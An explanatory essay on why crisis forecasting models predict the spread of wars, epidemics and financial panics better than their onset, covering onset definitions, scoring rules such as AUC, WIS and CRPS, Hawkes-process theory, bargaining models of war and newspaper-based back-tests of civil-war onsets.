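# Why forecasting models track how crises unfold but miss how they start

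## Onset, propagation and how forecasts of each are scored

Crisis forecasting estimates, usually as a number, how likely a war, an epidemic or a financial panic is and how bad it will get. Governments, central banks, health agencies and the United Nations use these forecasts. Political scientists, epidemiologists and economists build the models from past records, such as monthly battle deaths, weekly hospital admissions and credit growth. More recently, forecasters have also tried to predict when artificial intelligence systems will gain a given ability and how often they will cause harm.

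People who work with forecasting models often complain that the models follow a crisis tolerably well once it is under way but miss its beginning. Testing this complaint requires defining a beginning and deciding how to score a forecast of one, both of which are harder than they sound.

### When does a war start?

The onset of a crisis is the first period in which it is present after a specified length of time without it. Propagation is how the crisis grows, spreads, persists or dies down after onset.

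Much research on civil war relies on data from the Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP), which counts a conflict as active in any calendar year with at least 25 battle-related deaths and as a war at 1,000. The *UCDP/PRIO Armed Conflict Dataset Codebook* (Pettersson 2026) uses Eritrea, which the United Nations had joined to Ethiopia in 1952, to illustrate this rule. The thirty-year war there grew out of an exchange of fire between Ethiopian police and a small armed band under Hamid Idris Awate in September 1961. The first deaths came that month, but no year reached 25 until 1964. The dataset therefore has separate columns for the date of the first death and the date on which the count reached 25. A forecast that the war would start in 1963 would be two years late by the first column and a year early by the second.

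Whether deaths add up to a conflict year also depends on when they occur. Thirty deaths between June and September do, while the same thirty spread from November to February may not, because they are split between two calendar years. If a conflict goes quiet for a year and then resumes, UCDP codes a new episode, so one long conflict can produce several onsets. Mueller and Rauh (2021), in *The Hard Problem of Prediction for Conflict Prevention*, use a much lower threshold. They count any month with at least one death as conflict, and an onset is a month with a death after a month without one. None of these definitions is wrong, but a score for "predicting onset" means little without knowing which one the forecaster used.

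In an epidemic, whether a forecast concerns onset or propagation depends partly on the geographic unit. The cluster of unexplained pneumonia that doctors in Wuhan noticed in December 2019 was the onset of COVID-19 for the world. The virus's arrival in Italy was an onset for Italy but propagation for the world. A model that predicts arrivals in new countries well may still be unable to predict new diseases.

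### Triggers and vulnerabilities

A trigger is the event that sets off a crisis at a particular time. Vulnerabilities are the standing conditions that make a crisis likely if a trigger comes. In Eritrea, the trigger was the clash with the police, and the vulnerability was that Ethiopia was dismantling the self-government it had promised Eritreans. The trigger for COVID-19 was the first human infection, and scientists still dispute how it happened. The vulnerabilities were that nobody had immunity and that infected people could board a plane before they felt ill.

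Ben Bernanke, who chaired the US Federal Reserve during the financial crisis of 2007–09, distinguished the crisis's trigger, losses on subprime mortgages (home loans to borrowers with weak credit), from the vulnerabilities that amplified it. In *Some Reflections on the Crisis and the Policy Response*, Bernanke (2012) pointed out that subprime loans totalled well under a trillion dollars by the figures available at the time, whereas the earlier fall in dot-com shares had wiped out more than eight trillion and led only to a short, mild recession. He attributed the difference to vulnerabilities. In 2007 the losses fell on heavily indebted banks and brokers that relied on short-term loans lenders could withdraw, while the dot-com losses had been spread across many kinds of investor. In *Monitoring the Financial System*, Bernanke (2013) concluded that shocks of one kind or another are inevitable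 and that regulators should therefore concentrate on vulnerabilities.

That is a sensible way to run a central bank, but it doesn't try to predict when a crisis will start. Vulnerabilities change slowly. In *Learning from the Past and Stepping into the Future*, Ward, Metternich and colleagues list high unemployment, low growth, ageing dictators and religious divisions among the conditions behind the Arab Spring, the uprisings that began at the end of 2010. These conditions had all existed for years, so they were good reasons to expect an uprising at some point but gave little indication of the month it would start.

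A turning point is the moment when a series already under way changes direction or speed. Examples are the Eritrean rebels' capture of Afabet in March 1988 and the week in January 2021 when American COVID-19 cases began to fall after rising. Turning points are part of propagation, but as with onsets, extrapolating from the recent past gives the wrong forecast.

### Two questions that look alike

Suppose 20 of 100 countries are at war, and over the next month one war ends and another starts in a country that was at peace. A forecast that every country will stay as it is predicts 20 wars for the next month and gets 19 right. Across all 100 countries, it is right about 98. But it misses the new war, and it would miss every other onset too, because it never predicts that a country at peace will go to war.

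Whether there will be conflict next month is thus mostly a question of whether existing conflicts will continue, and a forecast can do well on it by repeating the present. *Why we fail to prevent civil wars* (Mueller and Rauh, 2016) describes a forecast of this kind, which predicts civil war wherever there was civil war the year before, as a crude picture of how governments and agencies direct their attention. To separate onset from continuation, a later working paper by Mueller and Rauh removes every month of a conflict after its first. This leaves a set of countries at peace, some of which are about to enter conflict.

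A forecast of no change can serve as a naive baseline, a simple rule that a model must beat to be credited with skill. The right baseline depends on the question. For forecasting how many people will die next month in a country at war, "the same as last month" is hard to beat. For forecasting where war will start, "no change" never predicts an onset, so a fairer baseline is the base rate (how often onsets happen per country and month, before considering anything else) or a rule based on the time since the last fighting.

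### Hits, false alarms and precision

A yes-or-no forecast has four possible results: a warning followed by an onset (a true positive, TP), a warning with no onset (a false positive, FP), an onset without a warning (a false negative, FN), and neither a warning nor an onset (a true negative, TN).

$$\text{true positive rate}=\frac{TP}{TP+FN}\qquad \text{false positive rate}=\frac{FP}{FP+TN}\qquad \text{precision}=\frac{TP}{TP+FP}$$

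The true positive rate is the share of onsets that the model predicted. The false positive rate is the share of quiet cases in which it raised an alarm. Precision is the share of warnings that turned out right. The last two are easy to confuse because both depend on the number of false alarms, but the false positive rate divides by the quiet cases and precision by the warnings. Mueller and Rauh confuse them in their 2016 column, where they describe the false positive rate as the share of warnings that did not materialise. The formulas in their working paper are correct.

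Most models produce a risk score, and the user picks a cutoff above which to warn. Lowering the cutoff catches more onsets but also raises more false alarms. Plotting the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every cutoff gives a curve. The area under it, the AUC, is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen onset above a randomly chosen non-event. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. In the imaginary hundred countries, a forecast of "no change" has an AUC of about 0.97 for predicting where there will be war, but exactly 0.5 for predicting where war will start.

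AUC does not take into account how rare onsets are. Suppose a model catches 80% of onsets and raises false alarms in 10% of country-months without one. In Mueller and Rauh's data on civil conflict, the monthly chance of a new onset is 40% when war has only just stopped and 0.2% in countries with no battle deaths for ten years. Over 10,country-months of each kind, 3,200 of the model's 3,800 alarms would be correct in the first group, but only 16 of 1,014 in the second.

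| | War just ended | Ten quiet years |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 40% | 0.2% |
| Onsets | 4,000 | 20 |
| Onsets caught (80%) | 3,200 | 16 |
| Quiet months | 6,000 | 9,980 |
| False alarms (10%) | 600 | 998 |
| Total warnings | 3,800 | 1,014 |
| Precision | 84% | 1.6% |

The model has the same skill in both columns, and the same AUC. Where war has just ended, five warnings in six are right. In the long-peaceful countries an official would receive about 63 warnings for each one that came true. With $b$ for the base rate, the general formula is

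$$\text{precision}=\frac{\text{TPR}\times b}{\text{TPR}\times b+\text{FPR}\times(1-b)}$$

A warning from this model multiplies the odds of an onset by eight (80/10) in any group of countries. Odds of 2 to 3 become 16 to 3, a probability of about 84%, while odds of 1 to 499 become 8 to 499, or about 1.6%. Even the second warning is useful, because a country at 1.6% deserves more attention than one at 0.2%, and an inexpensive precaution might be justified. But for even half its warnings in the long-peaceful group to be right, the model would have to cut its false alarms from 10% of quiet months to about 0.16% while still catching 80% of the onsets.

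Some cases fall in between, such as the one in the 2016 column, where civil war begins in roughly 2% of country-years. At that rate, a model that catches 90% of onsets and raises false alarms in 20% of quiet years issues about twelve warnings for each onset it catches.

Accuracy, the share of correct calls, is misleading here. In a medical comparison from Ward and colleagues, a disease affects 35 people in 1,000, and a test finds five of them but wrongly diagnoses 37 healthy people. Only 12% of those it diagnoses are ill. The test still classifies 93% of people correctly, but a doctor who declared everyone healthy without examining anyone would be right 96.5% of the time.

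### Scoring a range instead of a yes or no

Forecasts of propagation are usually about quantities, such as deaths next week, and good ones come with ranges. Interval coverage is how often the outcome falls inside the stated range. If a 95% range contains the outcome only 70% of the time, the forecaster was overconfident. Because very wide ranges can easily achieve high coverage, Bosse, Gruson and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R*, repeat the statisticians' rule that forecasts should be as narrow as possible subject to being calibrated, meaning that stated probabilities match observed frequencies. *EpiFlow* (2026), a paper on forecasting disease from wastewater, computes coverage for each date, as the share of places whose outcome fell inside the range. Average coverage over a whole year can look good even if the forecasts for nearly every place missed during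 the three weeks around a peak.

The weighted interval score, or WIS, puts width and misses into one number, where lower is better. Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, set it out for the COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collected many teams' forecasts for the United States. For a forecast with median $m$ and $K$ ranges, each running from $l_k$ to $u_k$ and meant to hold the outcome $y$ with probability $1-\alpha_k$, it comes to

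$$\text{WIS}=\frac{1}{K+\tfrac12}\left(\tfrac12|y-m|+\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left[\tfrac{\alpha_k}{2}(u_k-l_k)+\text{miss}_k\right]\right)$$

where $\text{miss}_k$ is the distance by which the outcome fell outside range $k$, or zero if it fell inside. Say a forecaster expects 180 deaths next week, with an 80% range of 100 to 300. If 250 people die, the range costs 0.1 × 200 = 20 and the median costs half of 70, and the score is 55/1.5, or about 37. If 340 die, the miss adds 40, the median costs 80, and the score is about 93. The units are deaths, so one can read the score as a kind of average error. The Hub asked for eleven ranges, from 10% to 98%.

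With many evenly spaced ranges the WIS approaches the continuous ranked probability score, CRPS, which works on the whole probability distribution:

$$\text{CRPS}(F,y)=\int\big(F(x)-\mathbf{1}(x\ge y)\big)^2\,dx$$

Here $F(x)$ is the forecast probability that the outcome will be $x$ or less, and the other term jumps from 0 to 1 at the actual outcome. The score measures the gap between the two curves. When the forecast is a single number, CRPS and WIS both equal the absolute error. Both scores are "proper", meaning that forecasters do best on average by reporting what they believe.

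The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) gives little reward for correctly forecasting a small risk of onset. Hegre, Vesco and colleagues (2024), in *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge*, chose it as the main score for a competition to forecast battle deaths. They wanted full distributions because a single best guess for a peaceful country is nearly always zero, whereas a distribution can show a small chance of many deaths. Their example is a country with a 1% chance of 120 deaths and a 99% chance of none. If those are the true probabilities, a forecast that matches them scores 0.012 when nothing happens and 117.6 when the 120 deaths occur. A forecast of zero deaths scores 0 and 120. Lower scores are better, and over many such months the correct forecast averages 1.188 and the zero forecast 1.2, a difference of 1%. If the chance of the 120 deaths were 0.2%, the difference would be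 0.2%.

An average CRPS over all countries in effect mostly measures how well models forecast propagation. *The geometry of conflict* (2026), which forecasts deaths on a map grid, similarly argues that models trained to minimise overall error gain too little from predicting a rare onset to justify the risk. It suggests scoring quiet zones separately, with a large bonus for predicting onsets.

One alternative is the logarithmic score, which depends only on the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. A forecaster who gave an outbreak zero probability receives an infinite penalty if it occurs. Conflict forecasters would incur that penalty regularly, which is one reason Hegre and colleagues used the score only as a secondary measure. Bracher and colleagues concede that CRPS may seem lenient about such misses. They also show that the choice of score can reverse the ranking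 of two forecasts. In their example, one forecast is centred on 60 and a slightly narrower one is centred on 80. When the outcome is 190, the logarithmic score ranks the first higher because it gave slightly more probability to extreme values, while the WIS ranks the second higher because its centre was nearer the outcome. Hospital managers planning beds would probably prefer the WIS, but someone mainly worried about missing an extreme event might prefer the logarithmic score.

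Scores measured in deaths also depend on how deadly the period was, so a rise in CRPS from 30 one year to 50 the next doesn't show that the forecaster got worse. The usual fix is to divide by the score of a naive baseline on the same cases. The relative WIS in *Comparing trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths* (2022) is essentially this ratio, adjusted for teams that skipped weeks, and a value below 1 means the model beat the baseline. Hegre and colleagues supply several baselines for conflict. One predicts zero everywhere, which is right for 87% of country-months. Another repeats the last observed count with a little spread, and a third uses the country's last twelve monthly counts as the forecast distribution.

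### What each kind of evidence can show

Theory can explain why the start of a crisis might be harder to forecast than its spread. In a self-exciting model, for instance, each event raises the chance of another, so earlier events help predict later ones, but there are no earlier events from which to predict the first. Theory alone cannot show how closely real wars or epidemics follow the model.

Back-tests score a model on past data that it was not fitted to. Mittermaier (2026), in *The role of theory in conflict prediction*, describes the basic method, in which researchers hold back the most recent year, for example, and treat it as a known "future". Mueller and Rauh repeat this month by month from 2005 to 2020. They train on everything up to one month, forecast the next, then add that month to the data. The main advantage of back-tests is that they can cover long periods, since only long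 records contain enough onsets to count. Their weakness is that later information can get into the test. Statistical agencies revise old figures, so a model tested on 2010 with today's version of the 2010 data may have information that nobody had then. Researchers also try many models and keep the one that does best on the held-back years, which Ward and colleagues call "second-order over-fitting". They consider a test much stronger if the data did not exist when the researchers built the model.

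A live forecast meets that standard because the forecaster records it before anyone knows the outcome. Teams in the VIEWS challenge submitted their predictions by 23 June 2024 for the twelve months from July, using data up to April. However, a single live year gives few onsets to score. If 150 countries have been quiet for ten years and each has a 0.2% monthly chance of an onset, a year would be expected to contain three or four onsets, too few to tell a good onset model from a poor one. Thirty ongoing wars would give 360 monthly death counts in the same year. Partly for this reason, the organisers also collected forecasts for each year from 2018 to 2023 and planned to give these back-tests and the live year about equal weight. They also had to score the live year on provisional death counts, since the final ones come later. GESDA's *Predicting the onset of armed conflict* notes another problem,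 that a published prediction can influence events. If a warning prompts successful mediation, for example, it is scored as a false alarm.

Panels collect probabilities from specialists or from generalists with good forecasting records. They are often the only option for events that have no dataset, such as a new kind of technology. Once the deadline passes, researchers can score a panel as they would a model. Until then, its answers are evidence of what informed people believe, and a wide spread among them is some indication that the evidence leaves the question open.

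Incident reports from laboratories, banks and computer systems are the best source on how failures happen, since a careful investigation can separate the trigger from the vulnerabilities and put events in order. But they omit the cases where nothing went wrong, which forecasters need to calculate base rates and false positive rates. A rising number of reports is also hard to interpret, because it may reflect more incidents, more use of the technology or more people reporting.

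## Theory: why spread is easier to forecast than the start

The self-exciting model, in which each event makes others more likely, is the simplest explanation for why spread is easier to forecast than onset. The statistician Alan Hawkes formulated the idea mathematically in 1971. *Hawkes Models And Their Applications* (Laub, Lee and colleagues, 2024) describes how researchers now use Hawkes processes to model earthquakes, infections and stock trades.

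### Events that set off other events

A Hawkes process gives the rate at which events arrive at any moment $t$:

$$\lambda(t)=\mu+\sum_{t_i<t}\alpha e^{-\beta(t-t_i)}$$

The background rate $\mu$ applies at all times. Each past event adds $\alpha$ to the rate at the time it happens, $t_i$, and that addition then fades at speed $\beta$. Suppose the events are outbreaks of fighting in one country, with $\mu$ = 0.02 a month, $\alpha$ = 0.8 and $\beta$ = 1. In a long quiet spell the rate is 0.02, or one outbreak every fifty months on average. Just after an outbreak it is 0.82. If nothing else happens, it falls to 0.31 after one month, 0.06 after three and almost 0.02 after six. The chance of at least one more outbreak in the month following an outbreak is about 41%, against 2% in a quiet month.

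Over time, each outbreak directly causes $\alpha/\beta$ = 0.8 others on average. Those cause others in turn, so a background outbreak has an average of 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.51 + … = 4 descendants, which makes a family of five with one background member. Laub, Taimre and Pollett (2015) use this reasoning in *Hawkes Processes* to derive the general rule that a randomly chosen event is a background event with probability $1-n$, where $n=\alpha/\beta$ is the branching ratio. Here that probability is 20%. Past events give no information about when background events will occur.

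Onsets come almost entirely from that 20%, because an onset is an event that follows a quiet period. Six months after a lone outbreak, it adds only about 0.002 to the rate, compared with a background of 0.02, so a new outbreak at that point is about ten times as likely to be a background event as a descendant of the first. A forecaster who knew all three parameters exactly would give nearly the same 2% probability for every quiet month, including the month in which war broke out. These forecasts would be perfectly calibrated but would barely help distinguish one quiet month from another.

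But this result assumes that $\mu$ is constant. Laub, Lee and colleagues note that researchers often let this background rate vary over time to allow for trends or seasons. If the background rate of war rose with unemployment, for example, tracking unemployment would help forecast onsets. So the Hawkes process shows how onset can be harder to forecast than spread, but the size of the gap in real crises depends on how much the background rate changes and whether anyone can measure it.

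In 1894 the seismologist Fusakichi Omori found that the rate of aftershocks is roughly inversely proportional to the time since the earthquake. The Epidemic-Type Aftershock Sequence (ETAS) model combines a similar decay with a steady background rate of earthquakes. In this model, every earthquake can trigger others, and large ones trigger far more than small ones.

In *Predictability in the ETAS Model of Interacting Triggered Seismicity*, Helmstetter and Sornette tested how well one could forecast earthquakes if the ETAS model were exactly true. They simulated 150 years of seismic activity, about 200,000 earthquakes, with a branching ratio of 0.8. They forecast each five-day period using the true model and parameters, so chance was the only source of error. The forecasts identified in advance only about 20% of the periods with more than ten earthquakes a day. The rest followed a strong earthquake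 that struck while activity was low. The simulation produced no matching group of false alarms, in which the forecast was high and activity stayed low.

Alarms that were on for 2% of the time caught a quarter of the earthquakes of magnitude 6 or more. Catching half of them took alarms for 20% of the time, because many large earthquakes were unrelated to earlier events. Helmstetter and Sornette call these figures lower bounds because they left out the earthquakes' locations, which would improve the forecasts. The model also draws each earthquake's magnitude at random, independently of earlier earthquakes. Under the rival "critical earthquake" theory, large earthquakes are more predictable than small ones, so forecasts could improve further.

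Epidemiologists use an equation of the same form. In Mishra, Berah and colleagues (2020), *On the derivation of the renewal equation from an age-dependent branching process*, the expected number of infections at time $t$ is

$$f(t)=\mu(t)+R\int_0^t f(t-\tau)\,g(\tau)\,d\tau$$

where $R$ is the reproduction number, the average number of people whom one infected person infects, and $g$ describes how long infection takes to pass from one person to the next. In the usual version $\mu(t)$ stands for a single first case and soon fades to nothing, so the equation describes an epidemic that has already begun. Mishra and colleagues added a term for repeated arrivals from outside, which could be travellers or viruses crossing over from animals. Epidemiologists mostly use renewal equations to estimate $R$ as an outbreak proceeds, according to *The time-dependent reproduction number for epidemics in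 heterogeneous populations* (2025).

If 1,000 people are infected and $R$ is 1.5, they will infect about 1,500 others. A forecaster who thought $R$ was 1.4 would be wrong by 100 people, or 7%. If nobody is infected, the second term is zero whatever $R$ is, and the forecast depends entirely on $\mu$. Large epidemics also run short of people to infect. *SIR-Hawkes* (2017) builds this limit into a Hawkes process by multiplying the event rate by the share of the population not yet infected, which links it to the standard epidemic model of susceptible, infected and recovered people. Once an epidemic is large, forecasters can use its size to help estimate when it must slow down.

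### Thresholds

Some systems hold steady while conditions slowly worsen and then change abruptly. Near such a threshold, theory predicts critical slowing down, in which the system takes longer to recover from small disturbances. Let $x_t$ be the distance of some quantity from its normal level, and suppose a share $a$ of any disturbance survives into the next period:

$$x_{t+1}=a\,x_t+\varepsilon_t$$

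If the random disturbances $\varepsilon_t$ have variance $\sigma^2$, then $x_t$ has variance $\sigma^2/(1-a^2)$. As $a$ approaches 1, recovery slows and the swings widen.

| Share of a disturbance that survives each period | Periods until half of it has gone | Variance of $x$ (if $\sigma^2$ = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.3 |
| 0.9 | 7 | 5.3 |
| 0.99 | 69 | 50 |

An analyst could in principle see these signs without understanding the mechanism behind them. The Hawkes process shows similar signs as its branching ratio approaches 1. According to the formulas in Laub, Taimre and Pollett's 2015 survey, raising $\alpha$ from 0.5 to 0.8 with $\beta$ = 1 makes the correlation between present and future event rates last two and a half times as long. It also multiplies the long-run variance of the number of events by almost sixteen.

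The warning appears only if the system approaches the threshold gradually. A standard textbook model of a tipping point makes this clear:

$$\frac{dx}{dt}=r+x^2$$

Here $r$ represents the standing conditions. While $r$ is negative, $x$ settles at $-\sqrt{-r}$, but if anything pushes it beyond $+\sqrt{-r}$, it grows without limit. The gap between those two points is $2\sqrt{-r}$, and so is the rate of recovery from a small disturbance. If $r$ drifts from $-1$ to $-0.01$, both fall from 2 to 0.2, and someone watching closely could notice the slower recovery. But a single upward shock larger than 2 tips the system while $r$ is still $-1$. Recovery before the shock was as fast as ever, so the earlier data contain no warning.

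Critical slowing down measures vulnerability. It is more likely to help anticipate a crisis that builds through slowly rising debt than an assassination or a virus's first jump into a human. Even in a slow build-up, a modest shock can tip a weakened system well before it reaches the threshold, so the date remains uncertain. The signs are also hard to read, because swings widen when disturbances get bigger, even if no threshold is near. With fifty yearly observations, an estimate of $a$ near 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.12, so an apparent rise to 0.7 could easily be chance.

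### Hidden information in wars and markets

Crises that people bring about by their own decisions are harder still to forecast, because those people also make forecasts and act on them. *War Is in the Error Term* (Gartzke, 1999) starts from a puzzle that the political scientist James Fearon set out in 1995. War destroys things that the two sides could have divided, so there is normally some settlement that both would prefer. Suppose two states dispute $100, and each has an even chance of winning a war but would lose $20 by fighting. War is then worth $30 to each on average, so any division that gives both more than $30 is better for both than war.

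Fearon's main answer was that each side hides its strength and its willingness to fight, and has reason to bluff about them. Suppose only state B knows its cost of fighting, which is equally likely to be any amount from $0 to $50. State A makes a single demand, which B can accept or refuse. B would always accept an even split. A larger demand gives A more if B accepts, but it risks war. A does best on average by demanding $65, which B will refuse if its cost of fighting is below $15, so the chance of war is 30%.

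Gartzke argued that a state would already have used anything it could find out about its opponent in choosing its demand. Shared knowledge therefore affects the terms of the settlement, while whether the two sides fight depends on what the state making the demand doesn't know. An observer who knows no more than that state can estimate the chance of war, say at 30%, but can't predict whether war will happen. Gartzke compared explaining a single war to accounting for "heads" in a coin toss. He expected researchers to become good at predicting crises but to remain little better than chance at predicting which crises turn into wars.

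The original article put the chance of war in this example at 50%, but it left out A's own cost of fighting, which makes A more cautious. Coletta and Gartzke (2003), in *Testing War in the Error Term*, corrected the chance to $\tfrac12-10/C$, where B's cost can be anything up to $C$. They point out that this makes the theory harder to test, because nobody can measure those costs well enough to know how many wars it predicts. Still, the chance is only 10% at $C$ = 25, so an observer with even a rough idea of the costs could rank crises by how dangerous they were.

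The argument assumes that leaders' beliefs are right on average. If leaders were consistently overconfident, an outsider could predict their mistakes. It also assumes that the forecaster knows no more than the two sides, and Gartzke accepts that someone with access to both sides' secrets might foresee a war. A more serious gap is the problem of commitment, where a state may attack now because it expects to be weaker later and cannot trust its rival's promises. Outsiders can sometimes see such shifts of power coming. Gartzke treats this as a rare cause of war between states but remarks in a footnote that it seems more important in civil wars, and most wars are civil wars. In *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars*, Clauset, Walter and colleagues (2025) count 191 civil wars and 38 wars between states since 1946.

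Economists make a similar argument about markets, which Gartzke cites as a parallel. If everyone learned that a share priced at $100 would fall to $70 next Friday, holders would sell on Thursday, others would sell on Wednesday to get ahead of them, and the price would drop to about $70 as soon as the news came out. Traders therefore remove any public signal that gives the date of a crash, but the risk of a crash remains. If a share has a 2% chance each month of losing 30% of its value, its price needs to rise by an extra 0.6% in the other months to compensate holders, and it can go on rising until the month of the crash.

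This works only if traders have enough money and patience to bet against an overpriced market. Someone who is right about a crash but two years early may go bankrupt first. It also applies only to things that people can easily trade, which excludes many bank loans. And it rules out only forecasts that would make money. After a crash, anyone can safely predict several weeks of large price swings, because a trader can't tell from that forecast whether to buy or sell.

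### What models gain from predicting rare events

Part of the gap may come from how researchers train their models. They usually choose settings that minimize the average error on past data, so better onset forecasts barely improve the training score, just as they barely improve an average CRPS. Suppose half of all peaceful countries have a 0.1% monthly risk of war, the other half have a 0.3% risk, and an indicator separates the two groups. A model that gives every country a 0.2% risk has an average squared error of 0.001996. Using the indicator lowers the error to 0.001995, an improvement of 0.05%. Now suppose half of the countries already at war have a 70% chance of still being at war next month and the other half have a 90% chance. An indicator that separates these groups cuts the error from 0.16 to 0.15, or about 6%.

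The onset indicator distinguishes countries whose risks differ by a factor of three, but most modern methods penalise complexity and could easily discard it because the gain is so small.

Conflict data are as lopsided as this example. *What can we Learn from Predictive Modeling?* (Cranmer and Desmarais, 2016) reports that more than a million wars between pairs of countries could have happened since 1816, and fewer than a thousand did. *The geometry of conflict*, by Thomas Schincariol, divides the map into cells about 55 km across, and only 0.2% of its observations contain any deaths. It finds that, given such sparse data, most models produce smoothed forecasts that resemble a blurred picture of the previous year's fighting. For the Kenya–Somalia border in the first half of 2023, the forecasting system VIEWS predicted that 19 cells would each have more than seven deaths, but only seven did.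 Schincariol's method, which looks for similar patterns in past conflicts, predicted eight such cells.

Researchers can make the difference in reward much smaller by training a model with the logarithmic score, under which the onset indicator in the example above improves the average by 1.8% and the war indicator by 6.5%. But no training method can help when there is no signal to learn, as in the Hawkes example, where the risk is 2% in every quiet month.

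### How clean is the split?

Events can cluster even if none of them causes another. In a hypothetical group of 100 countries, ninety have a 0.5% chance of fighting each month, ten have a 30% chance, and nobody knows which are which. If fighting breaks out in one country, the probability that it is one of the dangerous ten is about 87%, so the forecast for its next month is 26%. After a quiet month, the forecast is 2.6%. Recent fighting raises the forecast tenfold, as it might in a Hawkes process, even though the risk in each country never changes.

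The two explanations make different predictions. If the hidden risk is fixed, an outbreak five years ago is as informative as one last month, whereas the effect of contagion fades. But if the hidden risk rises and falls over the years, event counts alone may not be enough to distinguish it from contagion. The difference matters in practice because stopping one outbreak prevents later ones only if outbreaks cause one another. If they don't, better data on long-standing conditions should improve forecasts of where war will start.

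Cranmer and Desmarais forecast which country would start a conflict with which other country in each year from 1979 to 2001. Models that used only the history of past conflicts generally did better than models that used other characteristics of the countries, and combining the two kinds of information generally made the forecasts worse. Past conflicts therefore help to predict some onsets. This could be because an old fight causes a new one or because the same rivalry causes both.

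Wars, like epidemics, can have local onsets that are part of a wider spread. *The geometry of conflict*, by Schincariol, describes patterns in which one cell or a small cluster has steady fighting for months while short-lived violence spreads into the cells around it. The first death in one of those outer cells is an onset in that cell, but for the country it is part of the spread. Laub, Lee and colleagues call a process mutually exciting when events in one place raise the rate in another. If a district has a background rate of 0.02 a month and fighting next door adds 0.2, then about ten in eleven of the outbreaks that start there during that fighting have spread from the neighbour. A forecaster who watches only the district would treat all of them as unpredictable.

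Models can also fail to forecast spread. *A sequential ensemble approach to epidemic modeling* (Temfack and Wyse, 2025) simulates an epidemic in a population of 50,000 and forecasts it with a Hawkes model, an SEIR model (which moves people through susceptible, exposed, infectious and removed groups) and a weighted average of the two. In one scenario, transmission was low and steady from day 41 to day 80, then nearly tripled by day 93. The models used data up to day 79 to forecast the next three weeks, and none of the three forecasts showed the surge. The average error in the forecast reproduction number was 0.46 for the Hawkes model, 0.65 for SEIR and 0.55 for the combination. In a scenario where transmission stayed roughly stable, the errors were 0.05, 0.22 and 0.13.

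The design of the experiment made this result almost certain. Both models assume that transmission drifts at random from its present level, so their central forecast is that it will stay near that level. Nothing in the simulated cases before day 80 indicated a change. Looking for critical slowing down would hardly have helped, because by the simulation's figures each case went from infecting fewer than one other person to more than one within about five days. The 95% ranges contained the daily case counts throughout the surge, but only because they were wide. Temfack and Wyse had also set the background rate to zero, so they were testing a turning point in an existing epidemic, not the arrival of a new one. When they used the same models on Irish COVID-19 data from late 2020, the forecasts again struggled with changes in transmission.

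Even without a turning point, the final size of a crisis can be very uncertain. In the worked Hawkes example, the average family has five outbreaks, but 45% of background outbreaks have no descendants, and the standard deviation of family size is ten.

Clauset and colleagues find much larger variation in real wars. They divided each year's battle deaths by the previous year's for conflicts from 1946 to 2008. The most common result was no change (44% of cases for civil wars), partly because the dataset often spreads a war's total evenly over its years. Otherwise, deaths were about as likely to rise tenfold as to fall tenfold, except in very large civil wars, which tended to subside slightly. The data show no general tendency for fighting to die down, contrary to some theories, which imply that it usually should because battles reveal the strength that each side had hidden.

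A war's battle deaths in one year are therefore a reasonable forecast for the next year but a poor guide to its total. Its duration does not help much in predicting the total either. The Ethiopian government's war with the Oromo Liberation Front had lasted 25 years by 2008 and killed about 650 people in battle, while the Chinese civil war killed more than a million between 1946 and 1949. Clauset and colleagues found enormous uncertainty when they forecast the final size of several civil wars that were still under way in 2008.

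## Back-tests on civil wars

If fighting makes more fighting likely, a country's record of violence should predict the next outbreak well when a war has just ended and poorly when the country has been at peace for years. Mueller and Rauh tested this on monthly data for about 190 countries and searched newspapers for a signal that would predict outbreaks in the peaceful ones.

### The conflict trap

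The back-tests use monthly death counts for each country, drawn from UCDP's record of individual violent events since 1989. The counts cover fighting between governments and rebels, fighting between other armed groups, and attacks on civilians. The data contain 2,112 onsets in about 56,000 country-months, a rate of 3.8%.

That average combines very different monthly risks, from about 40% just after fighting stops to 0.5% after two quiet years and 0.2% after ten. Almost 90% of onsets come within two years of earlier violence. Political scientists call this pattern the conflict trap and often explain it by the damage that war does to a country's economy and politics. But part of the pattern comes from the one-death threshold, because a guerrilla war that kills nobody in March and two people in April counts as having an onset in April.

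Because of the trap, a forecaster can predict onsets well overall with three numbers for each country: the months since the last battle death, since the last month with 50 deaths, and since the last month with 500. A model that used only these had an AUC of 0.92 on onsets from February 2005 to August 2020. On the hard cases, countries without a battle death for ten years, its AUC was 0.53 (95% interval 0.44 to 0.63), about the same as guessing. The time since the last war helps distinguish a country three months into a ceasefire from one with decades of peace, but it helps little in comparing two countries that have both had decades of peace.

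### What newspapers add

For the peaceful countries, Mueller and Rauh collected more than four million articles that named a country or its capital in the headline or opening paragraph. About four-fifths came from BBC Monitor, which translates broadcasts and newspapers from over 150 countries. The rest came from the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post*, the *Economist* and LatinNews.

With so few onsets and so many words, some words would match past onsets by chance. They therefore used a topic model, a statistical method that finds groups of words that tend to occur together, without considering whether a war followed. It reduced the articles to 30 topics. One is full of words such as "kill" and "terrorist", and another of "export" and "tariff". Each country's news in a given month is then represented as 30 shares, one for each topic, that add up to 100%. The forecasting model used these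 shares and a running total of each, in which older months count for less.

A random forest then estimated the risk of an onset from the topic shares and the three history numbers. It averages the predictions of many decision trees, each of which sorts cases by a series of yes-or-no questions. In a simplified example tree, the first question is whether international relations make up less than about 10% of a country's recent news. Onsets followed 4.1% of the months below that line and 1.9% of those above it. The real forest had 400 trees with up to eight questions in a row. The researchers re-estimated both the topics and the forest for every month of the test, so news from 2020 could not affect a forecast for 2010.

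| AUC | All cases, next month | Hard cases, next month | Hard cases, next 3 months | Hard cases, next 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict history | 0.92 | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| News topics | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Both | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

Adding newspapers to the conflict history leaves the AUC in the first column at 0.92, but in the hard cases all of the forecasting skill comes from the news.

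These figures come from the December 2020 working paper. Mueller and Rauh's 2022 article describes the same method and also estimates that prevention could save $13 trillion if interventions are effective. That estimate depends on how many onsets the forecasts catch, so the forecasts probably changed little.

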